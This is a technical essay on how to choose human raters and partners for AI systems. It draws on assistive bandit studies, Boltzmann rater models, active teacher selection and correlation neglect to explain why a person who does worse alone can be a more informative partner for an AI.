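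Yet this player is an ideal partner for a robot that knows the strategy. If the player suggests the arm that the robot has just pulled, the pull produced a reward. If the player suggests another arm, it didn't. The robot can therefore reconstruct every reward and follow whatever strategy it would have used if it had seen the rewards, including the optimal one. With the right robot, the pair's regret equals that of the best possible player (Chan and colleagues, Proposition 5). The suggestions are poor advice about which arm to pull, but they let the robot work out every reward exactly. A player who suggested arm 1 after every reward and arm 0 after every failure would be just as useful to the robot, but would do very badly alone.

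A person who does better alone can make a worse partner. Suppose a player tries each of the two arms three times, then always suggests the one that paid more often, tossing a coin if they tie. This player settles on the better arm 84% of the time, so after the trial period their regret grows by only 0.063 per round on average, compared with 0.1 for win-stay-lose-shift. But when the player settles on the worse arm, a robot that sees only the suggestions cannot find out, so the team's regret also grows by 0.063 per round on average. With a win-stay-lose-shift player, the robot soon identifies the better arm and the team's regret stops growing.

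### How much the suggestions have to reveal

Mutual information gives a minimum for what the human has to communicate. Suppose there are N arms, each equally likely to be the best, and the robot picks a wrong arm with probability at most f. Someone who knows the robot's choice could then identify the best arm by asking two questions. Asking whether the robot was right resolves at most one bit of uncertainty. If it was wrong, which happens at most a fraction f of the time, asking which of the other N − 1 arms is best resolves at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The uncertainty left after seeing all the suggestions can't exceed the sum of these amounts:

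remaining uncertainty ≤ 1 + f log₂(N − 1)

This is Fano's inequality. The uncertainty at the start was log₂ N, and mutual information is the difference between the two, so

mutual information ≥ log₂ N − f log₂(N − 1) − 1 ≥ (1 − f) log₂ N − 1

The last expression is the bound in Proposition 6 of Chan and colleagues. With 16 arms, the robot needs at least 2.6 bits of information from the human's suggestions to be wrong at most 10% of the time.

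The bound is loose, and with two arms it is uninformative. But if the robot's error rate is known, we can tighten the bound by replacing the one bit for the first question with the actual uncertainty about whether the robot was right. An error rate of 16% then requires 0.37 bits, which is what the settler's suggestions provide. Halving the error rate would require 0.60 bits, so no robot could do it with the settler as its partner.

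To succeed, the robot needs both enough information and the ability to interpret it. The human's suggestions also can't reveal more about the best arm than the human has seen. If the robot never lets the human try an arm, even a human who communicates perfectly can't report on it.

### Testing the idea in simulation

Chan and colleagues simulated games with four arms and 50 rounds, with each arm's payout rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. They trained a neural network to play the robot for each of several human strategies, and averaged the results over 100,000 games. Besides win-stay-lose-shift, the strategies were:

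- ε-greedy, which usually picks the arm with the best average so far and otherwise picks at random
- Thompson sampling, which picks each arm as often as it is likely to be the best
- upper credible limit, a model of how people play, which favours arms that might turn out to be good
- the Gittins index, a near-optimal calculation

The Gittins index player did best without help, with a regret of 3.2. The win-stay-lose-shift player had a regret of 3.5 with its robot, which improved the total reward by 3.75. That implies a regret of about 7.3 alone. The Gittins player's regret rose to about 3.9 with a robot, but only because the training was imperfect. An ideal robot would have copied that player's suggestions and kept the regret at 3.2. In the simulation, a robot's help therefore let a player with more than twice the best player's regret almost catch up, as the theory predicts.

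The researchers also measured how much each strategy's first five suggestions revealed about the best arm. The more the suggestions revealed, the lower the team's regret, with a correlation of −0.82. Most of the strategies were versions of ε-greedy and Thompson sampling with different amounts of randomness, so the correlation arises partly because a robot learns more from a consistent partner than from an erratic one.

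### What happens when the robot misreads its partner

So far, each robot has been trained for its partner's strategy. Chan and colleagues also paired the robots with partners they were not trained for. The table gives the change in total reward compared with the human playing alone.

| Human's actual strategy | Robot trained for that strategy | Robot trained for ε-greedy | Robot trained for win-stay-lose-shift | Robot trained for someone who knows the best arm |
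|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −0.60 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | +0.66 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | −1.19 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.28 | −1.50 |

Win-stay-lose-shift gains the most from a robot that interprets it correctly. With a robot that is designed for someone who already knows the best arm, however, its regret rises to about 9.2, while the Gittins player's rises to only about 4.7. An organisation that already has an AI system is choosing among the people in the column for that system. If the system can't interpret a person's signals, that person's solo skill matters much more.

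The last column describes a common situation, because most methods for learning preferences assume that people know what they want and make random mistakes. That assumption harmed four of the five learners. The robot trained for ε-greedy was safer and helped all four imperfect learners, though usually less than a robot trained for the learner's actual strategy.

Even a correct model of the human may not help much. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, simulated a person who avoids risk too much and gave the robot an exact model of this bias. In a game where the riskier arm was better, the person earned 82.0 alone and 84.1 with the robot, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). An unbiased algorithm earned 100.4. In a game where the safer arm was better, correcting the bias reduced the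 reward from 161.4 to 159.2.

A robot can instead learn about people from recordings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help players build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like. They compared eight models of the player. Models that only maximised reward predicted real players' actions poorly and built much faster than people do. The best models for training assistants combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. Real players needed significantly fewer building actions with the assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an AI trained to imitate that expert. One general model of players was therefore enough to train an assistant that helped people the model had never observed.

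The human and the assistant can also adapt to each other as they work. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied repeated games in which what the human wants can change each round and the assistant sees the reward afterwards. In their method, the human changes strategy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. Over time, the pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different turn out to be the same. This suggests that a good partner for a learning assistant is predictable as well as informative.

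### Teaching a robot that doesn't expect it

A robot should interpret a person's actions differently depending on whether the person is teaching it or just doing the task. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who is just doing the task or to make the opposite mistake. They call people and robots that don't think about teaching "literal", and those that do "pedagogic".

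In their example, a robot watches a person walk and has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it's allowed. If it isn't, both take the pavement. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and the robot sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot concludes that there is still a one-in-three chance that the grass is allowed, while a pedagogic robot is certain that it isn't.

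Suppose the robot earns 3 points for crossing the grass if crossing is allowed, loses 1 point if it isn't, and earns nothing for staying off. The literal robot always crosses, since crossing is worthwhile even if there is only a one-in-three chance that it's allowed. The pedagogic robot crosses only after seeing the person do so.

| | Pedagogic person | Literal person |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic robot | 1.5 | 0.75 |
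| Literal robot | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Milli and Dragan proved that a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person, in any game where both share the payoff. The proof takes three steps. The literal robot's strategy is the best response to a literal person, so switching to the pedagogic robot can't help that person. The pedagogic person's strategy is at least as good as the literal person's when the robot is literal, because that is the robot it is meant to teach. And the pedagogic robot's strategy is the best response to a pedagogic person. The four pairs therefore rank in this order, with ties possible:

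1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, literal person
4. pedagogic robot, literal person

On the routes that Ho and colleagues had collected, the pedagogic robot did clearly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly, though not significantly, better than the pedagogic one. One reason is that only 70% of those people fitted the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations, including a matching share of people who fitted the literal model reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90% and barely affected the literal robot. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

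Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people didn't help, because a model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse for inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan illustrate this with a made-up set of nine observations and two models of a person. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as the other does, but gives the person's true preferences a lower probability, 12.5% compared with 14.8%.

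These results favour pairing a literal robot with people who teach, but they don't show that a literal robot is always good enough. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case in which the person can't correct it. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot thinks they probably want one at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side, which fits both goals. If the robot gave the person's true goal probability b beforehand, it now gives that goal probability 2b/(1 + b), however rational it believes the person to be. When b is below a third, the result is below a half, so the robot puts its block on top. Starting with a block on top wouldn't help the person either, because they don't want one there.

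A pedagogic robot can solve this problem by considering what the person would have done if they had wanted the other shape. They would have put their block on top, which would have left the robot in no doubt, so a block at the side must mean that both blocks belong there. Here the person can signal either goal without losing any reward, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that in such games one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies. But the proof assumes an almost perfectly rational person, and they tested the method only in simulation, whereas the weakness that Milli and Dragan found came from the behaviour of real people.

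### When the person's choices take effect

Win-stay-lose-shift works so well because the robot can ignore the player's bad advice. Chan and colleagues also tested two arrangements in which the human's choices take effect. In one, the human and the robot take turns pulling arms, and in the other, the robot decides each round whether to pull an arm itself or let the human do it. Robots still helped win-stay-lose-shift players in both arrangements, but the strategy was less attractive because every uninformed switch now used up one of the team's pulls. Strategies that revealed more to the robot remained easier to help.

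The case for choosing someone who does worse alone is stronger for raters than for people with the final say. A rater mostly provides information, which a developer can combine with other data before it affects anything, and even some of the rater's mistakes can be informative. Someone who approves or stops actions also makes the decision, so their errors directly harm the team's performance.

An experiment with real people found a similar gap between solo and joint performance, though it varied the AI rather than the person. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play 30-round games with six arms. An algorithm suggested an arm each round, and the person made the final choice. Two of the algorithms had nearly the same regret alone, 22 and 23, but people did 6 points better with the one at 22. A third algorithm had a regret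 of 36 alone, yet people did about as well with it as with the one at 23.

People changed their minds after seeing a suggestion only about once per game, but the suggestions influenced their later choices. The best partner also depended on the person. Most people who naturally explored widely at first and then settled scored highest with the algorithm that did the same. Nearly 40% of those who explored at a steady rate did best with the algorithm that scored 36 on its own, which also explored at a steady rate.

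## When do a rater's mistakes tell the AI more than correct answers?

The win-stay-lose-shift player gave bad advice, but a robot could work out from it which pulls had been rewarded. Raters who compare an AI system's outputs can be useful in a similar way. If a rater only makes mistakes when two outputs are almost equally good, each mistake is evidence that the outputs are close in quality. A rater who never makes mistakes doesn't provide this evidence.

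### How mistakes reveal the size of a gap

Most methods that learn from comparisons assume the Boltzmann model of choice. If option A is worth d more than option B, a rater picks A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

where β is the rationality parameter. Raters between random (β = 0) and error-free (infinite β) are more likely to slip when the gap d is small. The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on comparisons of summaries is a special case, with β set to 1 for every rater.

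| Gap d | β = 1 picks A | β = 2 picks A | Error-free rater picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 55.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 88.1% | 100% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 100% |

The error-free rater's choices show that A is better, but not by how much. Enough choices from the other raters show both. Solving the formula for the gap d gives d = ln(p / (1 − p)) / β, where p is the probability that the rater picks A. If a rater with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, d is about 1.

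Fisher information measures how much one answer helps estimate an unknown number. For a choice between two options, it is the square of the rate at which p changes with d, divided by the variance of the choice, p(1 − p). In the Boltzmann model, p changes at the rate βp(1 − p), so the Fisher information about d is I = β²p(1 − p). With n answers, the standard error of a good estimate is about 1/√(nI). The table shows the results for a gap of 1.

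| β | Correct choices | Fisher information per answer | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.42 | 240 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 22,000 |

Information rises at first as β increases, because a more reliable rater's choices respond more sharply to the gap between the options. It falls after β = 2.4 because mistakes become too rare to give a good estimate of their rate. A rater with β = 10 picks the worse option about once in 22,000 comparisons.

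Whatever the gap d, the most informative rater for a pair is one for whom βd is about 2.4, which means they get it right about 92% of the time. For a gap of 0.24, that rater has β = 10. An organisation can therefore also learn more from a reliable rater by assigning pairs with smaller gaps.

A rater asked the same question 240 times would remember earlier answers, so in practice an AI has to combine answers about many different pairs that share features.

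### When the size of the gap matters

An AI can pick the better of two options without knowing how much better it is, but the size of the gap matters when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a chatbot can give a cautious answer that is always adequate, or a bold one that is excellent half the time and useless otherwise. The bold answer is better on average only if the step from adequate to excellent is larger than the step from useless to adequate, and a rater's ranking of the three doesn't show which step is larger.

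Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an AI could learn from unlimited comparisons. Raters who follow the Boltzmann model make more mistakes when two options are closer in value, so their error rates reveal how much better one option is than another. Error-free raters reveal only the order of the options, which may not be enough to find the best course of action when outcomes depend on chance.

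Error-free raters can also reveal how much better one answer is than another if they are asked different questions, for example to choose between a guaranteed adequate answer and a coin toss between an excellent and a useless one. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between such gambles determine the value of every course of action, apart from the zero point and the unit of measurement. The advantage of error-prone raters therefore applies only to simple comparisons, in which the rater just says which option is better.

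### Choosing whom to ask next

Fisher information describes how well an AI can refine an estimate, but at the start, which option is better may still be uncertain. Suppose d is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3, which is two bits of uncertainty. An error-free rater's first answer shows whether d is positive, which removes one bit. The first answer from a rater with β = 1 removes only 0.44 bits.

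If the error-free rater picks A, the gap must be 1 or 3. Asking that rater again would add nothing, since they would pick A in either case. The next answer from the rater with β = 1 now removes 0.07 bits of uncertainty, and enough further answers would show whether the gap is 1 or 3.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, turned this reasoning into a rule for choosing raters. The AI knows each rater's β and has a probability for every possible value of the reward parameter w. It chooses a rater for each question in three steps:

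1. For each rater, it works out how its probabilities would change after each of the two possible answers.
2. It calculates how far the new probabilities would be from the truth on average, given what it currently believes about w and how likely each answer is.
3. It asks the rater with the lowest expected error.

Barnett and colleagues tested the rule on simulated restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had scores from 1 to 10 for cleanliness and spiciness, and either catered for vegans or didn't. The AI had to learn three weights, each between −10 and 10, for how much these features mattered. In each run it could ask 100 questions, choosing among 21 simulated raters with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Averaged over 100 runs, the rule produced more accurate weights than always asking the most reliable rater, choosing a rater at random, or always asking one with β = 1.

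The best β fell as the AI asked more questions. At first, the AI learned most from reliable raters, who quickly showed which restaurants were better. Once it was fairly sure of that, it learned more from raters who sometimes made mistakes. Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern when they modelled the AI's belief about a gap as a normal distribution. Reliable raters were more informative when the distribution was wide or centred on zero, but less reliable raters could be more informative when it was narrow and mostly on one side of zero.

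They also proved that the AI's belief converges on the true weights if it asks raters with a positive, finite β enough random questions. The proof fails for a rater with β = 0, whose answers give no evidence about the weights, and for an error-free rater, whose answers can't distinguish between sets of weights that imply the same choices.

Two details of the test limit what we can conclude from it about choosing people. First, the less reliable raters were still good at the task. At the typical gap between two restaurants, roughly 30 points, even a rater with β = 0.2, the lowest value above zero, picks the better one 99.8% of the time. Second, the researchers measured errors in the weights themselves, including their overall size. Doubling all three weights would leave the ranking of restaurants unchanged, so some of what the AI learned from mistakes may have made no difference to its recommendations.

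### When questions cost something

An AI that is already in use has to weigh asking questions against getting on with its work. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, model this as a hidden utility bandit. Each arm yields one of several items with unknown probabilities, and each item has a fixed value that the AI can't see. As in the assistive bandit, the AI never observes the rewards it earns. At each step, it can do one of two things:

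- pull an arm, see which item it yields, and earn that item's hidden value
- pay a rater to compare two randomly chosen items

Each rater has their own β and fee. Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection, keeps a probability for every combination of item values and arm probabilities. Before each step, it simulates possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Asking a question is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to improve later choices by more than the rater's fee. Barnett and colleagues' rule differs mainly in that it looks only one question ahead and ignores costs.

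In the main test, the AI recommended conferences to a student who wanted relevant research papers. Three conferences offered different mixes of three kinds of paper, and the AI could ask three professors which kinds were more relevant. The professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, and the only downside of asking was a day without a recommendation. Freedman and colleagues ran 20 versions of the problem 25 times each, for 1,000 steps per run.

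Active Teacher Selection earned more than methods that gathered information for a fixed period and then committed to one conference. It also beat a version of itself that decided when to ask but was given a random professor, and which usually failed to identify the best conference.

Freedman and colleagues note that the professor with β = 0.01 can sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50, who makes practically no mistakes. This is true in principle, but the first professor does barely better than chance, picking the better of two kinds of paper 52% of the time when they differ by 8 points. Estimating a gap with a standard error of one point would take about 40,000 of this professor's answers, far more than a run of 1,000 steps allows. Choosing which professor to ask probably helped mostly because it avoided the two unreliable ones.

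In a second experiment, COVID-19 tests took the place of raters. The AI had to find the better of two vaccines using symptom surveys at $1.20, antigen tests at $42 and PCR tests at $62. Active Teacher Selection identified the better vaccine with few tests. A method that assigned treatments at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward during the trial because it paid no testing fees, but it didn't identify the better vaccine.

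### Biases that make behaviour more informative

The Boltzmann model covers random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people who plan a series of decisions with a particular bias. Some cared too little about the future, some were too optimistic about chance events, some judged an experience by its best moment instead of its total, and some made random Boltzmann slips. An AI with an exact model of the person's bias then inferred their reward function from their decisions.

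In 20 randomly generated problems with 64 possible reward functions each, the AI could learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This happened at some strength of every type of bias except a distorted sense of how large gains and losses are. Many other strengths made learning worse, especially the most extreme ones.

A driving simulation shows how a bias can help the AI learn. A driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars, and the AI has to work out which of four possible weights the driver puts on speed, which is two bits of uncertainty. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight, so the AI learns almost nothing (0.006 bits). A driver who plans three steps ahead merges if speed matters little, but leaves the road to overtake if it matters a lot. The AI learns about one bit from this driver, even though they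 are worse at driving.

Chan and colleagues also proved that the difference between how much a rational person's choices reveal and how much an irrational person's reveal can be as large as possible. Suppose one action earns w, a positive whole number, and another earns nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, which reveals nothing about w. A person who follows the Boltzmann model takes it with a slightly different probability for each value of w, so someone who knew that probability exactly could work out w. But learning the probability may take a long time, because with β = 1 the person takes the worse action only about once in 149 choices if w is 5 and once in 404 if w is 6.

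All these gains depend on the AI knowing how the person is biased. When it wrongly assumed random Boltzmann slips, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. For example, a short-sighted person might go for a small reward nearby because they can't see as far as a larger one. An AI that overlooks this concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as valuable as the larger one. But in many cases, an AI that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed random slips.

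### Raters who are consistently wrong

In the simplest case, a rater gets every yes-or-no question wrong, and the AI can reverse the answers to learn exactly as much as it would from a rater who is always right. Similarly, a rater who tends to pick the worse option in comparisons has a negative β, but the information from each comparison, β²p(1 − p), is the same for β = −2 as for β = 2.

Statisticians can detect such raters without knowing the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for medical records that estimates each observer's error rates from the observations alone. Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, explain that methods of this kind start with the majority vote as a first guess at the correct labels. They then measure each rater's error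 rates against those labels, use the error rates to improve the labels, and repeat both steps until the results settle.

Raykar and Yu then score each rater by

(sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where sensitivity is the share of true claims that the rater labels true, and specificity is the share of false claims that the rater labels false. A rater who gets 90% of each kind right scores 0.64, and so does one who gets 90% of each kind wrong. Someone who labels at random scores 0. So does someone who labels every claim true, even though that person would be right 90% of the time if 90% of the claims were true. Accuracy would rank this person far above the rater who is reliably wrong.

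Raykar and Yu ran a simulation with 500 items and 30 raters: 10 good raters, 10 who reversed their labels and 10 who answered at random. The good and reversed raters filled the top 20 places in the ranking, in mixed order, and the random raters filled the last 10.

The method works only if most of the initial evidence favors the correct answers, because it can't distinguish ten good raters and one who reverses every answer from ten who reverse every answer and one good rater. If most raters share a misconception, the majority vote is wrong and the method may reverse the answers of the few who are right. Reversing answers also works only for raters, not for overseers whose decisions take effect immediately.

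### Why careless raters don't help

Mistakes are informative only if they depend on something the AI is trying to learn, such as the gap between two options, so none of this is a reason to hire careless raters. Suppose a rater makes no errors when paying attention but clicks at random on 30% of pairs. This rater picks the worse option 15% of the time, close to the 12% for a rater with β = 2 and a gap of 1. But the careless rater's error rate is the same for every gap, so the AI can't learn the gap's size from the mistakes. An AI that assumed this rater had β = 2 would estimate every gap at 0.87, whether the real one was 0.1 or 5.

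Carelessness also reduces how much the AI can learn from a useful rater. If the rater with β = 2 started clicking at random 30% of the time, the Fisher information at a gap of 1 would fall from 0.42 to 0.12 per answer, even if the AI allowed for the random clicks.

Raters can make mistakes because they are tired or rushed, or because they prefer long answers, and such mistakes have little to do with the gap in quality between two answers. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result about learning the size of that gap relies heavily on the exact form of the Boltzmann model and on unlimited data. They add that many other patterns of error wouldn't reveal the size.

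Forcing people to choose can also hide their indecision. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that a person may be undecided because little is at stake or because weighty considerations conflict. Once the person is forced to choose, both cases look like a clear preference in the data. If the person settles such cases in a way the model doesn't expect, the AI can learn the wrong priorities.

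### Finding out how reliable a rater is

In the Boltzmann model, β and the reward gap d appear only as a product, so an AI can't separate them using choices alone. A rater who picks A 73% of the time could have β = 1 and a gap of 1, or β = 2 and a gap of 0.5. If every rater had the same unknown β, this ambiguity would often be harmless, because it would scale all the estimated gaps equally. The ambiguity matters when raters have different β, or when the AI has to weigh the rewards against something else, such as a rater's fee.

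Freedman and colleagues show that answers to the same question are enough to compare raters. If one rater picks the better option 73% of the time and another 88%, the log odds are about 1 and 2, so the second rater's β is twice the first's. Finding the actual β values requires at least one pair of options with a known gap in value. In simulations with two raters whose true β values were 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is small enough to tell the two raters apart but too large to measure the β of the less reliable one.

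In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β by telling people what to aim for and measuring how well they did. In simulated grid worlds, four practice goals with five responses each were enough to estimate it. When people made many mistakes, an AI using the estimated β learned rewards much more accurately than one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as one given the true value.

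Overestimating people's reliability did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a rater picks the worse of two options whose values differ by 1. If the AI assumes a reliability of β = 1, it expects this mistake 27% of the time and updates only a little. If it assumes β = 10, it expects the mistake once in 22,000 times and treats the answer as near proof that the worse option is better. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend guessing low when there is no good estimate of β.

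Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but not with optimism. In a study with seven real people, it improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made hard to give. It mattered less for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly.

The methods of Barnett et al. and Freedman et al. also assume that all raters share one reward function and differ only in reliability. If raters disagree because they want different things, an AI that makes this assumption will mistake their disagreement for errors and conclude that the options are nearly equally good.

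## What does a person add to what the AI already knows?

In the simulations by Barnett and colleagues, the AI's only information about the options came from the raters. Most AI systems that people oversee have evidence of their own. A language model that checks a claim has usually learned from many of the same books and web pages as the person checking its answer, so it already has some of the information the person could offer.

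A person's worth to the team is therefore the value of their signal given the AI's signal. This is the best expected payoff achievable with both signals minus the best expected payoff achievable with the AI's signal alone. Candidate A in the fact-checking example was right 85% of the time overall but added nothing on the 20 low-confidence claims, because A's verdicts there repeated the AI's.

### A better estimator can be a worse partner

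Suppose a team must estimate an unknown number x, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The AI's signal is x plus an error with variance 1. The company can pair the AI with one of two people, A or B. A's signal has an error with variance 0.6, and the AI's signal is A's signal with more noise added, as if A had read a document and the AI had read a blurred copy. B's signal has an error with variance 1 that is independent of the AI's error.

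The team wants a low mean squared error, the average squared distance between its estimate and x. With normal, independent errors, each signal adds a precision of 1 divided by its error variance, and the team's prior knowledge of x adds 1. The best estimate has a mean squared error of 1 divided by the total precision. The AI alone therefore has an error of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, as does B alone, while A alone has an error of 1/(1 + 1/0.6) = 0.375.

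B and the AI together have an error of 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.333. A and the AI together still have an error of 0.375, because the blurred copy contains nothing that A hasn't already read.

| | Error alone | Error with the AI | Reduction in the AI's error | Information about x, alone | Information about x, given the AI's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.71 bits | 0.21 bits |
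| B | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.50 bits | 0.29 bits |

The last two columns are calculated as ½ log₂(error before / error after). The AI already has 0.50 of A's 0.71 bits and 0.21 of B's 0.50 bits. B and the AI share information even though their errors are independent, because both signals are about the same x, so the second signal always adds less information than it would alone.

B could be much less accurate and still match A as a partner. If B's independent error had a variance of 1.5, B's error alone would be 0.6, worse than the AI's, and the team's would be 0.375. With B's original accuracy, B is the better partner only if B's errors are sufficiently independent of the AI's. If their correlation were above 0.2, A would be better. A would also be better with a different AI whose errors were unrelated to either candidate's, giving a team error of 0.27 compared with 0.33 for B. A ranking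 of overseers therefore holds only for a particular AI, and an organisation may have to repeat it after changing systems.

These figures assume that the team combines the signals correctly. If it wrongly treats A's error and the AI's as independent, it gives A's signal a weight of 0.45 and the AI's a weight of 0.27, and expects an error of 0.27. The actual error is 0.42, which is higher than A's error would be without the AI.

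### Counting the same evidence twice

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) worked out when the mistake makes an AI's help harmful.

In their model, a person answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. The evidence consists of independent, equally informative cues. The person and the AI each see some of the cues, and the person also sees a share λ of the AI's. Each party adds up its cues to get a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the cues favour "yes" and negative if they favour "no". More cues make the sign more likely to be right.

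The person then multiplies the AI's number by t, their trust in the AI, adds the result to their own number, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Someone with t = 1 counts the AI's evidence in full, including the cues they have already counted themselves. A and the AI are the extreme case, with λ = 1.

Kong and colleagues proved that the AI makes such a person less accurate if both of these conditions hold:

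- λ is greater than 1 − t/2
- the AI has fewer than (t + 2λ − 2)/t times as many cues as the person

The table applies their formulas to a person who is right 76% of the time when working alone and has t = 1. The percentages in the last three columns are the AI's accuracy when it works alone.

| Share of the AI's cues the person has seen | The AI makes the person worse | The pair beats both | The AI alone beats the pair |
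|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | never | below 86% | above 86% |
| 50% | never | below 82% | above 82% |
| 70% | below 67% | 67% to 79% | above 79% |
| 90% | below 74% | 74% to 77% | above 77% |

The harm is small in these cases. With a 90% share, the person's accuracy falls to 75.1% at worst, when the AI alone would be right 65% of the time. The bigger loss is that the range in which the pair beats both the person and the AI alone almost disappears. A person who allowed for the shared cues would never do worse with the AI than either would alone.

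Distrust can partly make up for correlation neglect. With t = 0.5 and a 90% share, the AI starts to help once it is 71% accurate instead of 74%. But a distrustful person also makes less use of a strong AI, so the AI alone outperforms the pair from a slightly lower accuracy.

If an AI improves by picking up more cues at random from the same pool, its expected overlap with a person, λ, stays equal to the share of the pool that the person has seen. A more capable AI therefore doesn't necessarily overlap less. People who know more of a field will also tend to share more of the AI's cues, which is one reason solo skill can overstate what someone adds.

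Kong and colleagues studied how real people weigh an AI's advice, using data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, stated their confidence, saw the response of one of two AI models, and answered again. The analysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% after workers saw the AI's response.

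| | Person with the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 79.5% | 78.7% |

The workers gave the AI's evidence about 28.5% of the weight it deserved. With trust that low, the model predicts that the AI's help does harm only if people have already seen more than 86% of its cues. The estimated share was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning, so the experiment is a weak test of whether help becomes harmful when the model predicts it will. The experiment did show that people made some allowance for the evidence they shared with the AI, but it couldn't measure how much.

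The researchers then simulated workers whose trust in the AI was better calibrated. Whenever a worker's first answer differed from the AI's, a statistical rule picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised the pair's accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. With the weaker Llama model, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers who, unlike the rule, had read the AI's response and could judge its reasoning.

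### Testing whether a person knows something the AI doesn't

An organisation rarely knows which cues its AI and its candidates have seen, so it needs a way to detect complementary information from their answers. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether experts use information that an algorithm's inputs don't contain. It has four steps:

1. Find pairs of past cases in which the algorithm's inputs were identical or nearly so.
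2. Measure how well the expert's judgements fit the actual outcomes.
3. Swap the expert's two judgements within some of the pairs, chosen at random, and measure the fit again. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often the swapped judgements fit at least as well as the real ones.

If an expert knows nothing beyond the algorithm's inputs, swapping their judgements between two cases with the same inputs should, on average, make no difference to how well the judgements fit the outcomes. If swapping nearly always makes the fit worse, the expert must be using information the algorithm doesn't have.

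Suppose a company has 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim that look the same to the AI. Candidate B from the fact-checking example, who is right 70% of the time, gets both claims right in about 49 pairs, gets both wrong in 9, and gives both the same verdict in 42. Someone with no extra information would be as likely to get both wrong as both right. They would produce a split of 49 to 9 or better less than once in a million attempts. Candidate A always agrees with the AI, so they give both claims the same verdict in every pair, which provides no evidence that they have extra information.

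Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors who decided whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors used information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than their decisions. Someone comparing only accuracy would have had reason to replace the doctors with the score, which would have lost that information.

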